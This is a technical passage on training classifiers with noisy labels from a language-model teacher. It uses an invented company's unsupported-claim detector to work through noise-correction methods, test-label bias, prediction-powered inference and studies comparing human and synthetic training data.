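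Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally infeasible even for very simple kinds of rule, so most training programs minimise a smoother penalty instead. The guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to them. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, cite a proof by Long and Servedio that uniform noise can make some simple classifiers trained this way no more accurate than guessing. Ordinary results are much better than this worst case. When Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, flipped labels at random in a small benchmark, a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 90.6% with 20% of the labels flipped and to 88.5% with 40%.

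The decision also stays the same only if the threshold is 0.5. Suppose missed claims do so much harm that the company wants to flag everything with a *p* above 0.2. With 20% uniform noise, the matching value of *q* is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the company left the threshold at 0.2, the detector would flag practically everything, because *q* never falls below 0.2.

### Class-dependent noise moves the decision point

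Now suppose the teacher misses 30% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 2% of supported ones. The probability of an "unsupported" label becomes

*q* = 0.70*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*) = 0.02 + 0.68*p*.

A student trained on these labels flags a claim if *q* is above 0.5, which means

*p* > (0.50 − 0.02) / 0.68 = 0.71.

The student therefore passes every claim whose true probability of being unsupported lies between 0.50 and 0.71. More data will not change this, because it only brings the student's estimate closer to *q*. If the two error rates were swapped, the decision point would be 0.29, and the student would flag too many claims.

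The shift would be hard to detect from the overall error rate. If 10% of claims are unsupported, only 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 4.8% of the labels are wrong, and uniform noise at that rate would leave the decision point at 0.5. The damage also depends on how many claims fall in the affected range. If nearly all claims are clear-cut, with *p* close to 0 or 1, the shift hardly matters.

If the company knows both rates, it can fix the problem simply by lowering the student's threshold from 0.5 to 0.36, because a *p* of 0.5 corresponds to a *q* of 0.02 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.36. The student doesn't need retraining, because *q* still rises with *p* and so ranks the claims in the right order. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies this theory to telescope data, concludes that finding the threshold is the only difficulty under this kind of noise.

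### Input-dependent noise can teach the error

Angluin and Laird give a small example of what goes wrong when the error rate varies from item to item. Two items are both truly positive, and one makes up 10% of the examples and the other 90%. The labels are wrong for 60% of the rare item's examples and 48% of the common item's, so fewer than half of all labels are wrong. The correct rule, which calls both items positive, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that calls only the common item positive disagrees with 47.2%, so a student that minimises disagreements picks the wrong rule.

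The company's teacher could cause the same problem by treating "unsupported" as "false". Suppose it mislabels 60% of true claims that the documents never mention. If the student can recognise such claims as a group, it will tend to label them all the way most of them are labelled in the training data. The table shows how likely that label is to be wrong.

| Claims of this kind in the training data | Teacher wrong on 60% | Teacher wrong on 40% |
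|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If the teacher mislabels 40% of one kind of claim, more data lets the student learn the correct labels, but if it mislabels 60%, more data reinforces the errors. The student can then do worse on these claims than the teacher, which labelled 40% of them correctly. If these claims make up 3% of all claims, the teacher's 60% error rate on them adds only 1.8 percentage points to the overall error rate that an audit would find.

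Zhu and colleagues turn this into a general measure, the relative signal strength. For a task with two labels, it is

(*q* − 0.5) / (*p* − 0.5),

or 0 if this is negative. Under uniform noise it equals 1 − 2*r* for every claim. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.6, it is 0.25, so the student can learn the right answer but needs much more data. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.4, it is 0, because the most likely silver label is the wrong one.

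They then prove limits on what any training method can achieve with noisy labels alone. Suppose the signal strength is 0 for 3% of claims. In the worst case, every method's error rate is at least 1.5 percentage points higher than the best possible detector's, however much data it gets, because it can only guess on those claims. For ordinary training that ignores the noise, the gap is at most 3 points, plus an amount that shrinks as the data grows. A cleverer algorithm therefore has little room to improve on ordinary training unless it has other information, such as gold labels. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion, with a minimum error proportional to the noise level.

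Noise that depends on the text is not always this harmful. Menon and colleagues prove that the best decision at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same if the error rate is below one half for every text and doesn't depend on the true label. They also show that the ranking of examples stays the same if errors are most common on borderline cases and meet some further conditions. They consider this a reasonable model of human annotators. Errors from a misread guideline don't fit the model, because a true claim that is missing from the documents is not a borderline case under the company's rules.

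With more than two categories, a teacher can be wrong more than half the time on a given kind of text without misleading the student. If it picks the right category 40% of the time and each of four wrong ones 15% of the time, the right category is still its most common label.

Angluin and Laird also describe a way to estimate uniform noise without gold labels. The correct rule disagrees with the labels at the noise rate, so the lowest disagreement rate of any rule is an estimate of the noise rate. The company can't rely on this method because a student can learn to reproduce a mistake that the teacher makes consistently, and the low disagreement between them would make the labels look clean.

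### Using the seed set to correct the training

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) notes that most methods of correcting for class-dependent noise need the two error rates, which earlier work either assumed or estimated, for instance from clean labels. The company can estimate the teacher's rates from its 160 calibration replies, which contain about 800 claims, 80 of them unsupported. If the teacher misses 24 of the 80 and wrongly flags 14 of the other 720, its error rates are the 30% and 2% used above.

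With only 80 unsupported claims, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 20% to 41%, which puts the corrected threshold between about 0.30 and 0.41. The whole range is below 0.5, so even a rough correction is better than none. The company should calculate the rates only on calibration replies that pass its filter, because the student never trains on replies that fail it.

Natarajan and colleagues build the correction into the training itself. A loss is the penalty that a student receives for its prediction on one example, and training adjusts the student to make the average loss small. Let *a* be the loss on a prediction if the claim is unsupported, and *b* the loss on the same prediction if the claim is supported. The corrected method replaces them with

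- (0.98*a* − 0.30*b*) / 0.68 if the silver label is "unsupported"
- (0.70*b* − 0.02*a*) / 0.68 if the silver label is "supported".

For a truly unsupported claim, the teacher gives the first label 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time. The average corrected loss is then

[0.70(0.98*a* − 0.30*b*) + 0.30(0.70*b* − 0.02*a*)] / 0.68 = *a*.

The terms with *b* cancel, leaving the loss that a correct label would have given. The same calculation for a supported claim gives *b*. On average, the student therefore trains as if the labels were clean, but the loss varies more from one example to the next. This variation grows as the divisor (1 minus the two error rates) gets smaller, so noisier labels again require more data.

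The paper's other method keeps the ordinary loss but weights the two labels differently. With these error rates, "unsupported" labels get a weight of 0.64 and "supported" labels 0.36, which has the same effect as moving the threshold to 0.36. "Unsupported" labels need the extra weight because the teacher mislabels 30% of unsupported claims but only 2% of supported ones.

Both methods have similar guarantees, but they performed very differently in practice. Natarajan and colleagues flipped 30% of the positive labels and 10% of the negative ones in six small benchmark datasets. The corrected loss reached 84.4% accuracy on the Heart dataset, compared with 57.0% for the weighting method, but on the Image dataset the weighting method did better, with 89.3% compared with 82.6%. The theory assumes the error rates are known, but in these experiments the researchers chose the settings that worked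 best on held-out noisy data. They also found that moderate errors in the rates usually did little harm to the corrected loss, which is encouraging for a company that has to estimate them from 80 claims.

Neither method can fix errors concentrated on one kind of claim. Suppose the calibration set contains 25 claims that are true but undocumented, and these account for 18 of the 24 claims the teacher missed. The teacher then misses 72% of the undocumented claims and about 11% of the rest, so a single miss rate of 30% is wrong for both groups. The company could estimate a rate for each group, but with only 25 undocumented claims it would do better to correct the prompt and have the teacher relabel the batch.

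### Correcting one type of error at a time

Labels in many extraction tasks can be wrong in several ways. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) studied named entity recognition, which means marking names in a text and giving each a type, such as person or place. They used two open models, gpt-oss-120b and a large Qwen3 model, to label four datasets, and kept three sets of labels for each. The models missed names, marked words that weren't names, chose wrong types and misplaced the boundaries of names.

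The mix of errors varied widely. In the most accurate labels for BC5CDR, which covers chemicals and diseases, 63% of the errors were missed names and 0.3% were wrong types. In one set of labels for news articles, half of the errors were wrong types and 21% were missed names.

The researchers' method looks for suspect labels during training. If the student's prediction for a word differs from the silver label, one of them is wrong. The method uses the student's confidence to decide whether the label is probably right, and if not, leaves the word out of the loss. Earlier work applied one confidence threshold to all such words. Merdjanovska and colleagues instead tried versions that check only one group, such as words the teacher left unmarked (possible missed names) or words it marked as names. The table shows F1 on human-labelled test data for DistilBERT, a small language model, averaged over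 the three sets of labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | All suspect words, one threshold | Only unmarked words | Only marked words | Trained on clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 69.6 | 64.4 | 70.7 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| NoiseBench (news) | 73.7 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 89.9 |
| OntoNotes | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 56.6 | 76.1 |
| Wikigold (Wikipedia) | 62.2 | 62.4 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 73.4 |

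The paper reports gains of 0.8 to 2.0 points, and 4.6 points for one set of Wikigold labels. These figures come from the best of several versions on each dataset, and a project would need clean test data to know which version was best. The paper's recommended default, checking only unmarked words, gains an average of 0.65 points across the four datasets. Even the best versions close only 5% to 12% of the gap between ordinary training and training on clean labels.

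The wrong labels account for most of that gap. When the researchers left out exactly the wrongly labelled words in the news dataset, F1 came close to the score with clean labels. Finding those words is hard. The single threshold did worse than ordinary training on three of the four datasets, and checking both groups with separate thresholds also removed too many useful labels. The researchers found no "single unified error mode" that one correction could target.

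The method itself needs no gold labels, but choosing the right version of it requires some, to find out which type of error is most common. The best version targeted the most common type in nine of the 12 sets of labels. When one type clearly dominates, a seed set of a few hundred examples should be enough to identify it.

### Wrong labels in the test set

The company may also want to test its detector on more than 200 replies and have the teacher label the extra ones. Wrong test labels bias the measured score, and having the teacher label more replies does not reduce that bias.

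Suppose the test data contains 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 are unsupported. The labels have a sensitivity (recall) of 95%, so 950 of the unsupported claims are labelled correctly. Their specificity is also 95%, so 95% of the 9,000 supported claims are labelled correctly and the other 450 are labelled unsupported. In total, 1,400 claims are labelled unsupported, and almost a third of these labels are wrong.

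The detector's true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. If its errors are independent of the errors in the labels, it flags 90% of the 950 and 10% of the 450, or 855 + 45 = 900 claims. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 900 / 1,400 = 64%. Most of the apparent misses are supported claims that the detector correctly left unflagged.

The result is very different if the detector repeats the labels' errors. Suppose it has the same true sensitivity and specificity, but its errors include all of the labels' 50 missed claims and 450 false flags. It then flags 900 + 450 = 1,350 of the 1,400.

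| | True value | Measured, with independent errors | Measured, with repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 64% | 96% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% | 75% |

Such a test can rank two detectors in the wrong order. A better detector with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95% and independent errors would have a measured sensitivity of only 66%, compared with 96% for the worse detector that repeats the labels' errors. This is a danger when one teacher labels both the training and the test data, because the student learns some of the teacher's mistakes. In an experiment by Merdjanovska and colleagues, 79% of the names that students missed were in places where the language model had also made an error.

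Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated independent label errors in medicine, where hospitals test diagnostic models against labels that a language model extracts from radiology reports. They generated 10,000 artificial cases, varied the share of patients with the disease, and set the labels' sensitivity and specificity between 90% and 100%. With 10% of patients ill and a label specificity of 90%, a perfect diagnostic model had a measured sensitivity of about 53%. The paper's abstract gives this figure for a specificity of 95%, but that specificity would give 1,000 / 1,450 = 69%.

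The bias depends heavily on how common the disease is. With 30% of patients ill, the measured sensitivity of a perfect model never fell below 79%. With 90% ill, a label sensitivity of 90% cut the model's measured specificity to about 53%. Chavoshi and colleagues therefore recommend prompts that avoid false positives when the finding is rare and false negatives when it is common. For a company whose detector looks for rare unsupported claims, the best prompt for labelling test data may therefore differ from the best one for labelling training data.

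In 5,000 random trials per setting, they also found that noisy labels usually made a model look worse than it was. They warn that these trials assume independent errors, so the result does not apply to a student tested on its own teacher's labels.

### Correcting a score with a few gold labels

The company doesn't have to choose between a small test with gold labels and a large one with silver labels. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. It calculates the score on the large silver set, then uses the gold set to measure how far silver labels distort that score:

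corrected score = score on the silver set + (score with gold labels − score with silver labels, both on the gold set).

Suppose the teacher labels 20,000 new claims, and the detector's labels match the teacher's on 95.0% of them. The teacher also labels the 1,000 claims in the company's 200 test replies. On those claims, the detector matches the teacher's labels 94.4% of the time and the human labels 92.0% of the time, so scoring it against the silver labels overstates its accuracy by 2.4 points. The corrected accuracy on the new claims is 95.0 − 2.4 = 92.6%.

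The correction works whether the detector's errors are independent of the teacher's or copied from them, because the gold set measures their combined effect. The teacher's accuracy affects only the width of the range around the result. If the teacher is wrong on 4.8% of the gold claims, that range is about 1.4 points either way, compared with 1.7 points for the gold labels alone, so the 20,000 silver labels add as much information as about 480 more gold ones would.

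That is a modest gain for so many labels. With two possible labels, the corrected score's range depends mainly on the teacher's error rate, while the range from gold labels alone depends on the detector's error rate. The method therefore helps most when the teacher is much more accurate than the detector. If the teacher were wrong on only 1% of claims, the corrected score's range would shrink to about 0.7 points. If the teacher were wrong more often than the detector, the corrected score would be less precise than a score from the gold labels alone.

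For a rare category, the company will care more about recall than accuracy. Recall is the share of all claims that are both unsupported and flagged, divided by the share that are unsupported. The company can therefore correct each share separately and then divide.

The gold claims must come from a random sample of the same kind of replies as the silver claims, and none can have appeared in the teacher's prompt. If the 20,000 new claims concern a product that didn't exist when people labelled the 200 replies, the 2.4-point correction may no longer be right. The company would then need people to label a random sample of the new replies.

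## Experiments on models trained with generated labels

*Self-Instruct* showed early on that a model can learn a lot from flawed data. Only about 54% of the examples GPT-3 wrote were valid in every part, but training GPT-3 on them raised its average ROUGE-L score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. The original GPT-3 often didn't answer an instruction at all, so much of the gain probably came from learning to respond in the right form, which a model can learn even from an example with a wrong answer. A detector that only answers yes or no has less to gain this way, because the label is most of what it can learn from an example.

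### Students trained on GPT-4's labels

*Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024) compared small classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels with classifiers trained on human labels for the same texts. It used 14 yes/no tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a speech in Congress discusses immigration. The human labels were in password-protected archives, so GPT-4 had probably not seen them in training. For each task, GPT-4 labelled 1,000 texts using the original annotators' instructions, which the researchers had adjusted slightly after a trial on 250 other texts. They tested every classifier on 1,000 further texts with human labels. The table gives medians over the 14 tasks.

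| | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 itself | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| BERT trained on 1,000 GPT-4 labels | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| BERT trained on 1,000 human labels | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| BERT trained on 250 human labels | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

BERT's F1 fell by only about 0.04 when GPT-4's labels replaced the human ones, and it was much higher with 1,000 GPT-4 labels than with 250 human ones. F1 fell more for other student models, with the median dropping from 0.64 to 0.54 for DistilBERT and from 0.55 to 0.42 for RoBERTa.

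BERT also made different kinds of errors with human and GPT-4 labels, despite similar F1 scores. Models trained on GPT-4's labels found more of the positive cases but raised many more false alarms. The clearest example is detecting references to political groups in headlines and social media posts. With human labels, BERT had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.54. With GPT-4's labels, its recall rose to 0.82 but its precision fell to 0.21, so about four in five of its flags were wrong.

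GPT-4's own scores on this task imply that about 6% of the texts referred to a political group and that GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 11% of the others. BERT repeated these false positives, which suggests that they followed a pattern, since it should have learned to ignore most of them if they had been random. Pangakis and Wolken noticed one pattern when they adjusted their prompts. GPT-4 tended to flag texts only loosely connected to the category. For example, it counted any speech that mentioned a foreign country as a speech about immigration.

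In a larger set of 27 tasks, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024) found that GPT-4's recall exceeded its precision on 20. Newer teachers may not show this pattern, and the invented company's teacher shows the opposite one. A project can check whether its own teacher has higher recall or higher precision with a few hundred gold labels.

How much a student loses also depends on how clearly people can define the label. Ul Haq, Rigoni and Sperduti (2025), in *LLMs as Data Annotators*, trained RoBERTa to mark names and other terms in four public datasets. They kept up to 30% of the human-labelled training sentences as a stock of prompt examples and had language models label the rest. On news articles, where the labels were people, places and organisations, the best student reached an F1 of 89.7%, 2.7 points below a model trained on human labels. The gap was 1.2 points for rare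 names in noisy online text and about three points for a dataset with 11 types of term.

On SkillSpan, where the task is to mark soft skills in job adverts, the best student reached 34.1%, far below the result with human labels. The marked phrases average 4.7 tokens, compared with 1.6 in the news articles, and what counts as a skill is often debatable. Marking the company's unsupported claims is more like marking soft skills than marking names. The news dataset is also so well known that the teachers may have learned some of its labels in training, which would make the gap there smaller than it would be on unfamiliar text.

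### Replacing human examples with synthetic ones

In the experiments above, people wrote the texts and a model supplied only the labels. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, had GPT-3.5 write the examples too. Four of their eight datasets were about fact verification, which means deciding whether a source text supports a claim. This is close to the company's task. The other four datasets contained questions about a text.

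Ashok and May gave GPT-3.5 three human examples and a source text, and had it write a new claim or question for that text. For claims, the prompt also specified the label. Without a specified label, about 90% of the claims GPT-3.5 wrote were true, compared with 33% to 60% in the human data. Ashok and May then kept the number of training examples fixed, replaced a growing share of the human examples with synthetic ones, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on each mixture. All test examples came from the original datasets.

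On almost every dataset, replacing 90% of the human examples lowered performance only a little, but replacing the last 10% as well lowered it a lot. The table gives the results for the question datasets in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many word sequences an answer shares with the reference. The last two columns come from a separate experiment with 5,000 training examples and are averages of three runs.

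| Dataset | All human | 90% synthetic | All synthetic | 5,000 examples, 125 human | 5,000 examples, none human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 | 38.4 | 19.1 |
| FairyTaleQA | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 | 36.9 | 28.4 |
| QAConv | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 | 69.5 | 59.6 |

The students with 125 human examples beat those with none in all 12 pairs of runs. The same pattern held on the fact verification datasets, with other students, and with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as teachers. With only 1,000 training examples the results were noisier, and in a minority of cases the human examples made no difference or the students without them did better.

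The size of the drop on CoQA is somewhat suspect. In one run, a student with 250 human examples scored 25.3, while one with 125 scored 42.8. Ashok and May trained the question-answering students with a learning rate of 0.01, which is very high for this kind of training, so some of the low scores may come from failed training rather than from the synthetic data.

A further test suggests why 125 examples matter so much. Ashok and May trained students on two of the fact verification datasets and tested them on a third. Accuracy again fell as the synthetic share rose, for example from 70.0% to 64.4% on WANLI, but steadily, without a sudden drop at the end. Ashok and May conclude that a few human examples have an outsized effect only when they come from the same dataset as the test. The student can then learn from them the habits of that dataset's annotators, such as how long an answer should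 be and how they treat borderline claims.

The synthetic questions and answers were longer than the human ones, though the claims were about the same length. GPT-3.5 also copied more of the source text's wording, while people rephrased. If supported claims repeat the source's words, a fact verification student may learn to look for matching words instead of matching facts. The synthetic data for the FEVER dataset produced a worse student than the human data, but not because it lacked variety. About 5.5% of the synthetic claims were duplicates, compared with 20% of the human ones.

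The company wants its detector to follow its own annotators, so including a few human-labelled examples in the training data should help. After choosing its prompt and filters, the company could add the 160 calibration replies to that data, but it would then need other labelled replies for any later decision.

### Spending the same money on people or a model

Synthetic examples cost far less than human ones, so a project deciding how to spend its budget needs to compare what the same amount of money buys of each, rather than equal numbers. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for preference data, which consists of pairs of replies to the same request with the better reply marked. Developers train assistants on such pairs to make the assistants' replies more helpful.

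Banerjee and colleagues estimated that a human-labelled pair cost $1.30. For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote both the conversations and the replies, and a larger Qwen model chose the better reply by majority over 32 votes. This cost about one cent per pair for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries of Reddit posts. A budget of $100 therefore bought 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness pairs. They trained three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on each kind of data. Another model then judged whether each trained model's reply was better than a reference reply. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won.

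At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars, after which the win rate levelled off or fell. For example, the helpfulness win rate of Olmo-3-7B dropped from 0.88 to 0.79 when the budget rose from $400 to $1,000. The model also ended more of its replies mid-sentence. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that additional pairs from one small generator and one judge add less and less new information.

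Models trained on human data improved more slowly but kept improving as pairs were added. With 10,000 human pairs, which cost $13,000, two of the three models overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness, but none did on summaries. Small amounts of human data could make a model worse. Qwen-2.5-7B won 41% of its summary comparisons before training, 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and 42% after 6,000.

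Mixing the two kinds of data didn't help. On summaries, for instance, Llama-3.1-8B had a win rate of 0.72 with its best synthetic set, 0.59 with human data alone and between 0.52 and 0.56 with mixtures. Banerjee and colleagues advise practitioners to use only one kind. This seems to contradict Ashok and May's advice to add a little human data, but the experiments differ in several ways.

Banerjee and colleagues tested mixtures only at a total budget of $13,000, of which they spent 95% to 99% on human data. From the prices, I calculate that roughly 13% to 44% of the helpfulness pairs were human-labelled, and that every mixture contained at least 9,500 human-labelled pairs.

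The mixtures that did well in Ashok and May's experiments had 2.5% human examples. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a small, well-chosen human set could raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping.

**One experiment held the number of examples constant, and the other held the cost constant.** Ashok and May's results can be converted into prices because they estimated how many additional synthetic examples would give the same improvement as 200 human ones. The average was about 17,700 for WANLI, or 88 synthetic examples for each human one. The median was about 36,900 for FairyTaleQA, or 185 to one. For FEVER, where extra data of either kind soon stopped helping, the median was 237, or about one to one. These figures come from a fitted curve, and Ashok and May warn against taking the largest ones literally.

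At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, a human pair costs as much as 127 synthetic helpfulness pairs or 67 synthetic summary pairs. If prices were similar for fact verification and question answering, human examples would be the better purchase for FairyTaleQA, and WANLI would be a close call. Synthetic examples would be the better purchase for FEVER, even though a human example there is worth far more than a synthetic one.

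**The tests measured different things.** Ashok and May compared the students' answers with human ones, and BLEU gives higher scores to answers phrased like the annotators'. This favours training on human examples. Banerjee and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the judge, which may favour students that learned from another model's preferences. On helpfulness, it agreed with two human judges on 72% and 76% of comparisons, and they agreed with each other on 80%. On summaries, it agreed with them on 78% and 66%, and they agreed with each other on 60%. These checks covered only 50 comparisons per task, and both human judges were co-authors.

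The judge's instructions for summaries also put format and conciseness ahead of accuracy and coverage. Students trained on synthetic pairs wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens across all budgets, compared with 213 for students trained on human pairs. The instructions may therefore explain part of the synthetic data's lead on summaries.

The human datasets also varied in quality. Training on SHP, whose preference labels are inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, lowered the helpfulness win rate of all three models below its level before training. HelpSteer3, whose annotators compared assistant replies under written guidelines, gave much better results.

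*Optimizing Cost-Efficiency with LLM-Generated Training Data for Conversational Semantic Frame Analysis* (Matta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also fixed the budget, but tried mixtures ranging from all human to all synthetic data. The task was to mark cooking actions and their details, such as times and temperatures, in Japanese interviews. A human-annotated stretch of dialogue cost about $8.70, and one that GPT-4 wrote and labelled cost about 20 cents. Across budgets from $200 to $12,800, the best mixture contained more synthetic data when the budget was smaller. With a large budget, adding synthetic data could make the student worse.

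They also compared real dialogues labelled by GPT-4 with dialogues that GPT-4 had both written and labelled. The two kinds of data were about equally useful, although nearly all of the cost of the first kind came from the dialogues themselves. For this task, GPT-4 was a better substitute for human-written text than for human labels.

These results give the company a reason to start with the teacher's labels, which cost little, and to watch for the point where adding more stops helping. The company's teacher is much stronger than the 8-billion-parameter generator in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, so that point may come later, and the trained model may perform better by then.

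### One student, two sets of test labels

Ventirozos and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 814 car adverts in which Gemini had linked phrases to catalogue features. For each advert and feature, the model had to find the words that mention the feature, or answer that there are none. Its F1 was 68.4% on 111 adverts labelled by Gemini and 55.2% on 210 labelled by humans.

The gap of 13.2 points has more than one possible cause. The two scores come from different adverts as well as different labels, so the human-labelled adverts may have been harder. Rare features explain little of the gap, because adjusting for how common the features were in each set accounts for only about one point. The researchers' usual procedure also keeps the version of the student that does best on the validation adverts. Here those adverts had Gemini's labels, so the procedure would have slightly raised the score on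 Gemini's labels. Scoring the student on the same adverts with both sets of labels would separate the effect of the labels from that of the adverts.

Errors in the human labels also account for some of the gap. Ventirozos and colleagues examined 60 cases where the student disagreed with the human label and found that the human label was wrong in about a third. In some of these, the student had correctly linked the word "Immobiliser" to the catalogue entry of that name, while the annotators had linked nothing. In another, an annotator had linked "DAB Radio" to an exterior styling pack, and the student had correctly found no mention of the pack. If the 60 cases were a random sample, the true share of disagreements caused by human label errors could plausibly be between 23% and 46%.

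The student missed 962 features that people had marked and reported 674 that they had not. If a third of each group were errors in the human labels, correcting them would raise the student's F1 from 55% to a roughly estimated 67%. This estimate is too high because the audit covered only disagreements. It left out any cases where the student and the annotators made the same mistake, and correcting those would lower the score.

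The student also made real mistakes, such as missing a parking sensor that the seller had described as "front and rear sensors". Only 77 of its disagreements with the human labels were about where a phrase starts or ends, so this student was much worse at deciding whether a feature was present than at marking its boundaries.

Gemini's own labels scored 70.2% against the same human labels. Comparing this score with the student's isn't a fair measure of what the student lost, because Gemini only had to link phrases that people had already corrected, while the student also had to find the phrases.

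### Comparing kinds of noise

In theory, random label errors mostly have the same effect as having less training data, while systematic errors can teach the student something false. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared several kinds of error on a task much like the company's. They collected 3,224 answers that three language models had given to questions with reference documents. People labelled every sentence, and an answer counted as unfaithful if any sentence contradicted the documents or made a claim missing from them.

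The researchers trained Mistral-7B on the human labels and on four noisy versions of them. The first version used a commercial language model's labels. For the second, they simulated badly trained annotators by choosing one or more annotators and using their labels wherever these differed from the final labels. For the third, they replaced randomly chosen final labels with the label of an annotator who had disagreed. For the fourth, they flipped labels at random. They tested each trained model on the same human-labelled answers.

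| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| Made by a language model | 0.643 | 70.1% |
| Dissenting annotators | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Dissenting labels | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 73.2% |

All four kinds of noise lowered F1, but by only 0.02 to 0.03. Random flips gave the lowest F1 and the highest accuracy, even higher than with clean labels, so the ranking depends on the measure. Chen and colleagues single out patterned noise as the harmful kind in their summary, but in discussing these results they report no significant difference between patterned and random noise. Their discussion fits the table better than their summary does.

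The amount of noise is also uncertain. The paper gives 15% for every noisy set but reports 74.9% accuracy for the language model's labels, which would mean about 25% were wrong. If the 25% figure is right, the model's labels lowered F1 the least despite containing the most errors. Under the formula for uniform noise, flipping 15% of the labels makes a dataset about as useful as one with half as many labels, all clean, because (1 − 2 × 0.15)² = 0.49. A small drop in F1 is plausible if doubling the data would have helped the student little.

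The choice of labels mattered much more in testing. Chen and colleagues gave a language model three examples in its prompt and had it judge the test answers. Its judgements had an F1 of 0.93 against labels made by a language model, but the same judgements had only 0.69 against human labels. The model-made labels came from a similar prompt, so the judging model probably repeated many of their errors. The theory predicts this danger for a student tested on its own teacher's labels.

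A detector trained on HaluEval, a dataset in which GPT-3.5 wrote wrong answers on request, had an F1 of 0.996 on further answers of this kind. Detectors trained and tested on mistakes that models made unprompted reached only 0.67 and 0.66 on two datasets. Answers written to be wrong seem to have features that make them easy to detect. A company that inserts unsupported claims into replies to get more training data should therefore test its detector on ordinary replies, because a high score on altered ones would be weak evidence of how well it works in use.

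### Correcting labels or removing items

When a check finds a faulty item, a project can correct it or discard it. Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023, *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*) tried both on texts that GPT-3 had written for eight classification tasks, such as sorting film reviews by sentiment. They made the texts more varied by raising the temperature and making GPT-3 less likely to reuse words it had already used often, but the texts then matched their intended labels less often. They trained BERT on the generated texts.

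Replacing every wrong label raised the student's accuracy by 14.4 percentage points on the most varied texts. The two methods for increasing variety raised accuracy by 9.4 points with the original labels and by 17.8 points with the corrected labels.

But Chung and colleagues corrected these labels with a simulated annotator, not a person. For each task, they used the most accurate model they had, which in seven of the eight cases was a classifier trained on the original human-labelled data. A project with a few hundred human labels has no such model, so the 14.4 points are an estimate of what accurate labels could achieve rather than what the project should expect.

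In a version with less checking, the simulated annotator checked only 90, 180 or 270 texts, and small classifiers trained on those corrections relabelled the rest. With 180 checked texts, the students trained on the most varied data began to outperform GPT-3 at classification. A few hundred corrections can therefore be useful even if nobody checks the remaining texts.

For the other approach, one of the researchers read 360 texts per task and marked those that were off topic or fitted none of the labels. Four tasks had almost no such texts. For the other four, a classifier trained on these marks removed similar texts from the full set. This had no consistent effect on the student's accuracy. There may have been too little to remove, since such texts made up more than 4% of the total in only one task. Chung and colleagues also suggest that the classifier may have removed useful borderline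 examples. The filter looked for irrelevant texts and not for wrong labels, so the experiment doesn't show that filtering is useless in general.

Pangakis and Wolken tested a way to filter out wrong labels. For each task, GPT-4 labelled 1,250 texts three times, and they dropped the roughly 250 texts whose three labels did not all match. The consistent labels were about 19% more accurate than the inconsistent ones. But training BERT on only the consistent labels gave an average F1 0.004 lower than training it on all the labels. The change ranged from a gain of 0.036 on one task to a loss of 0.066 on another.

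The formula for uniform noise helps explain why such a good filter made no difference. GPT-4's median accuracy was 88%. If 12% of the 1,250 labels were wrong, the full set would be worth 1,250 × 0.76² = 722 clean labels. Dropping the 250 inconsistent labels would lower the error rate to about 8%, and the remaining 1,000 would be worth 1,000 × 0.84² = 706. The filter removed many wrong labels, but it also discarded enough correct ones to offset the benefit. GPT-4's errors weren't uniform, so this is only an approximation.

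The filters that Yu and colleagues tested on mathematics and science questions did improve their student model, even when all the training sets were the same size. Generating and solving difficult questions produced more errors to remove, and the researchers could generate new questions to replace the rejected ones. Similarly, if the company has plenty of unlabelled replies, it can keep labelling until enough of them pass the filter.

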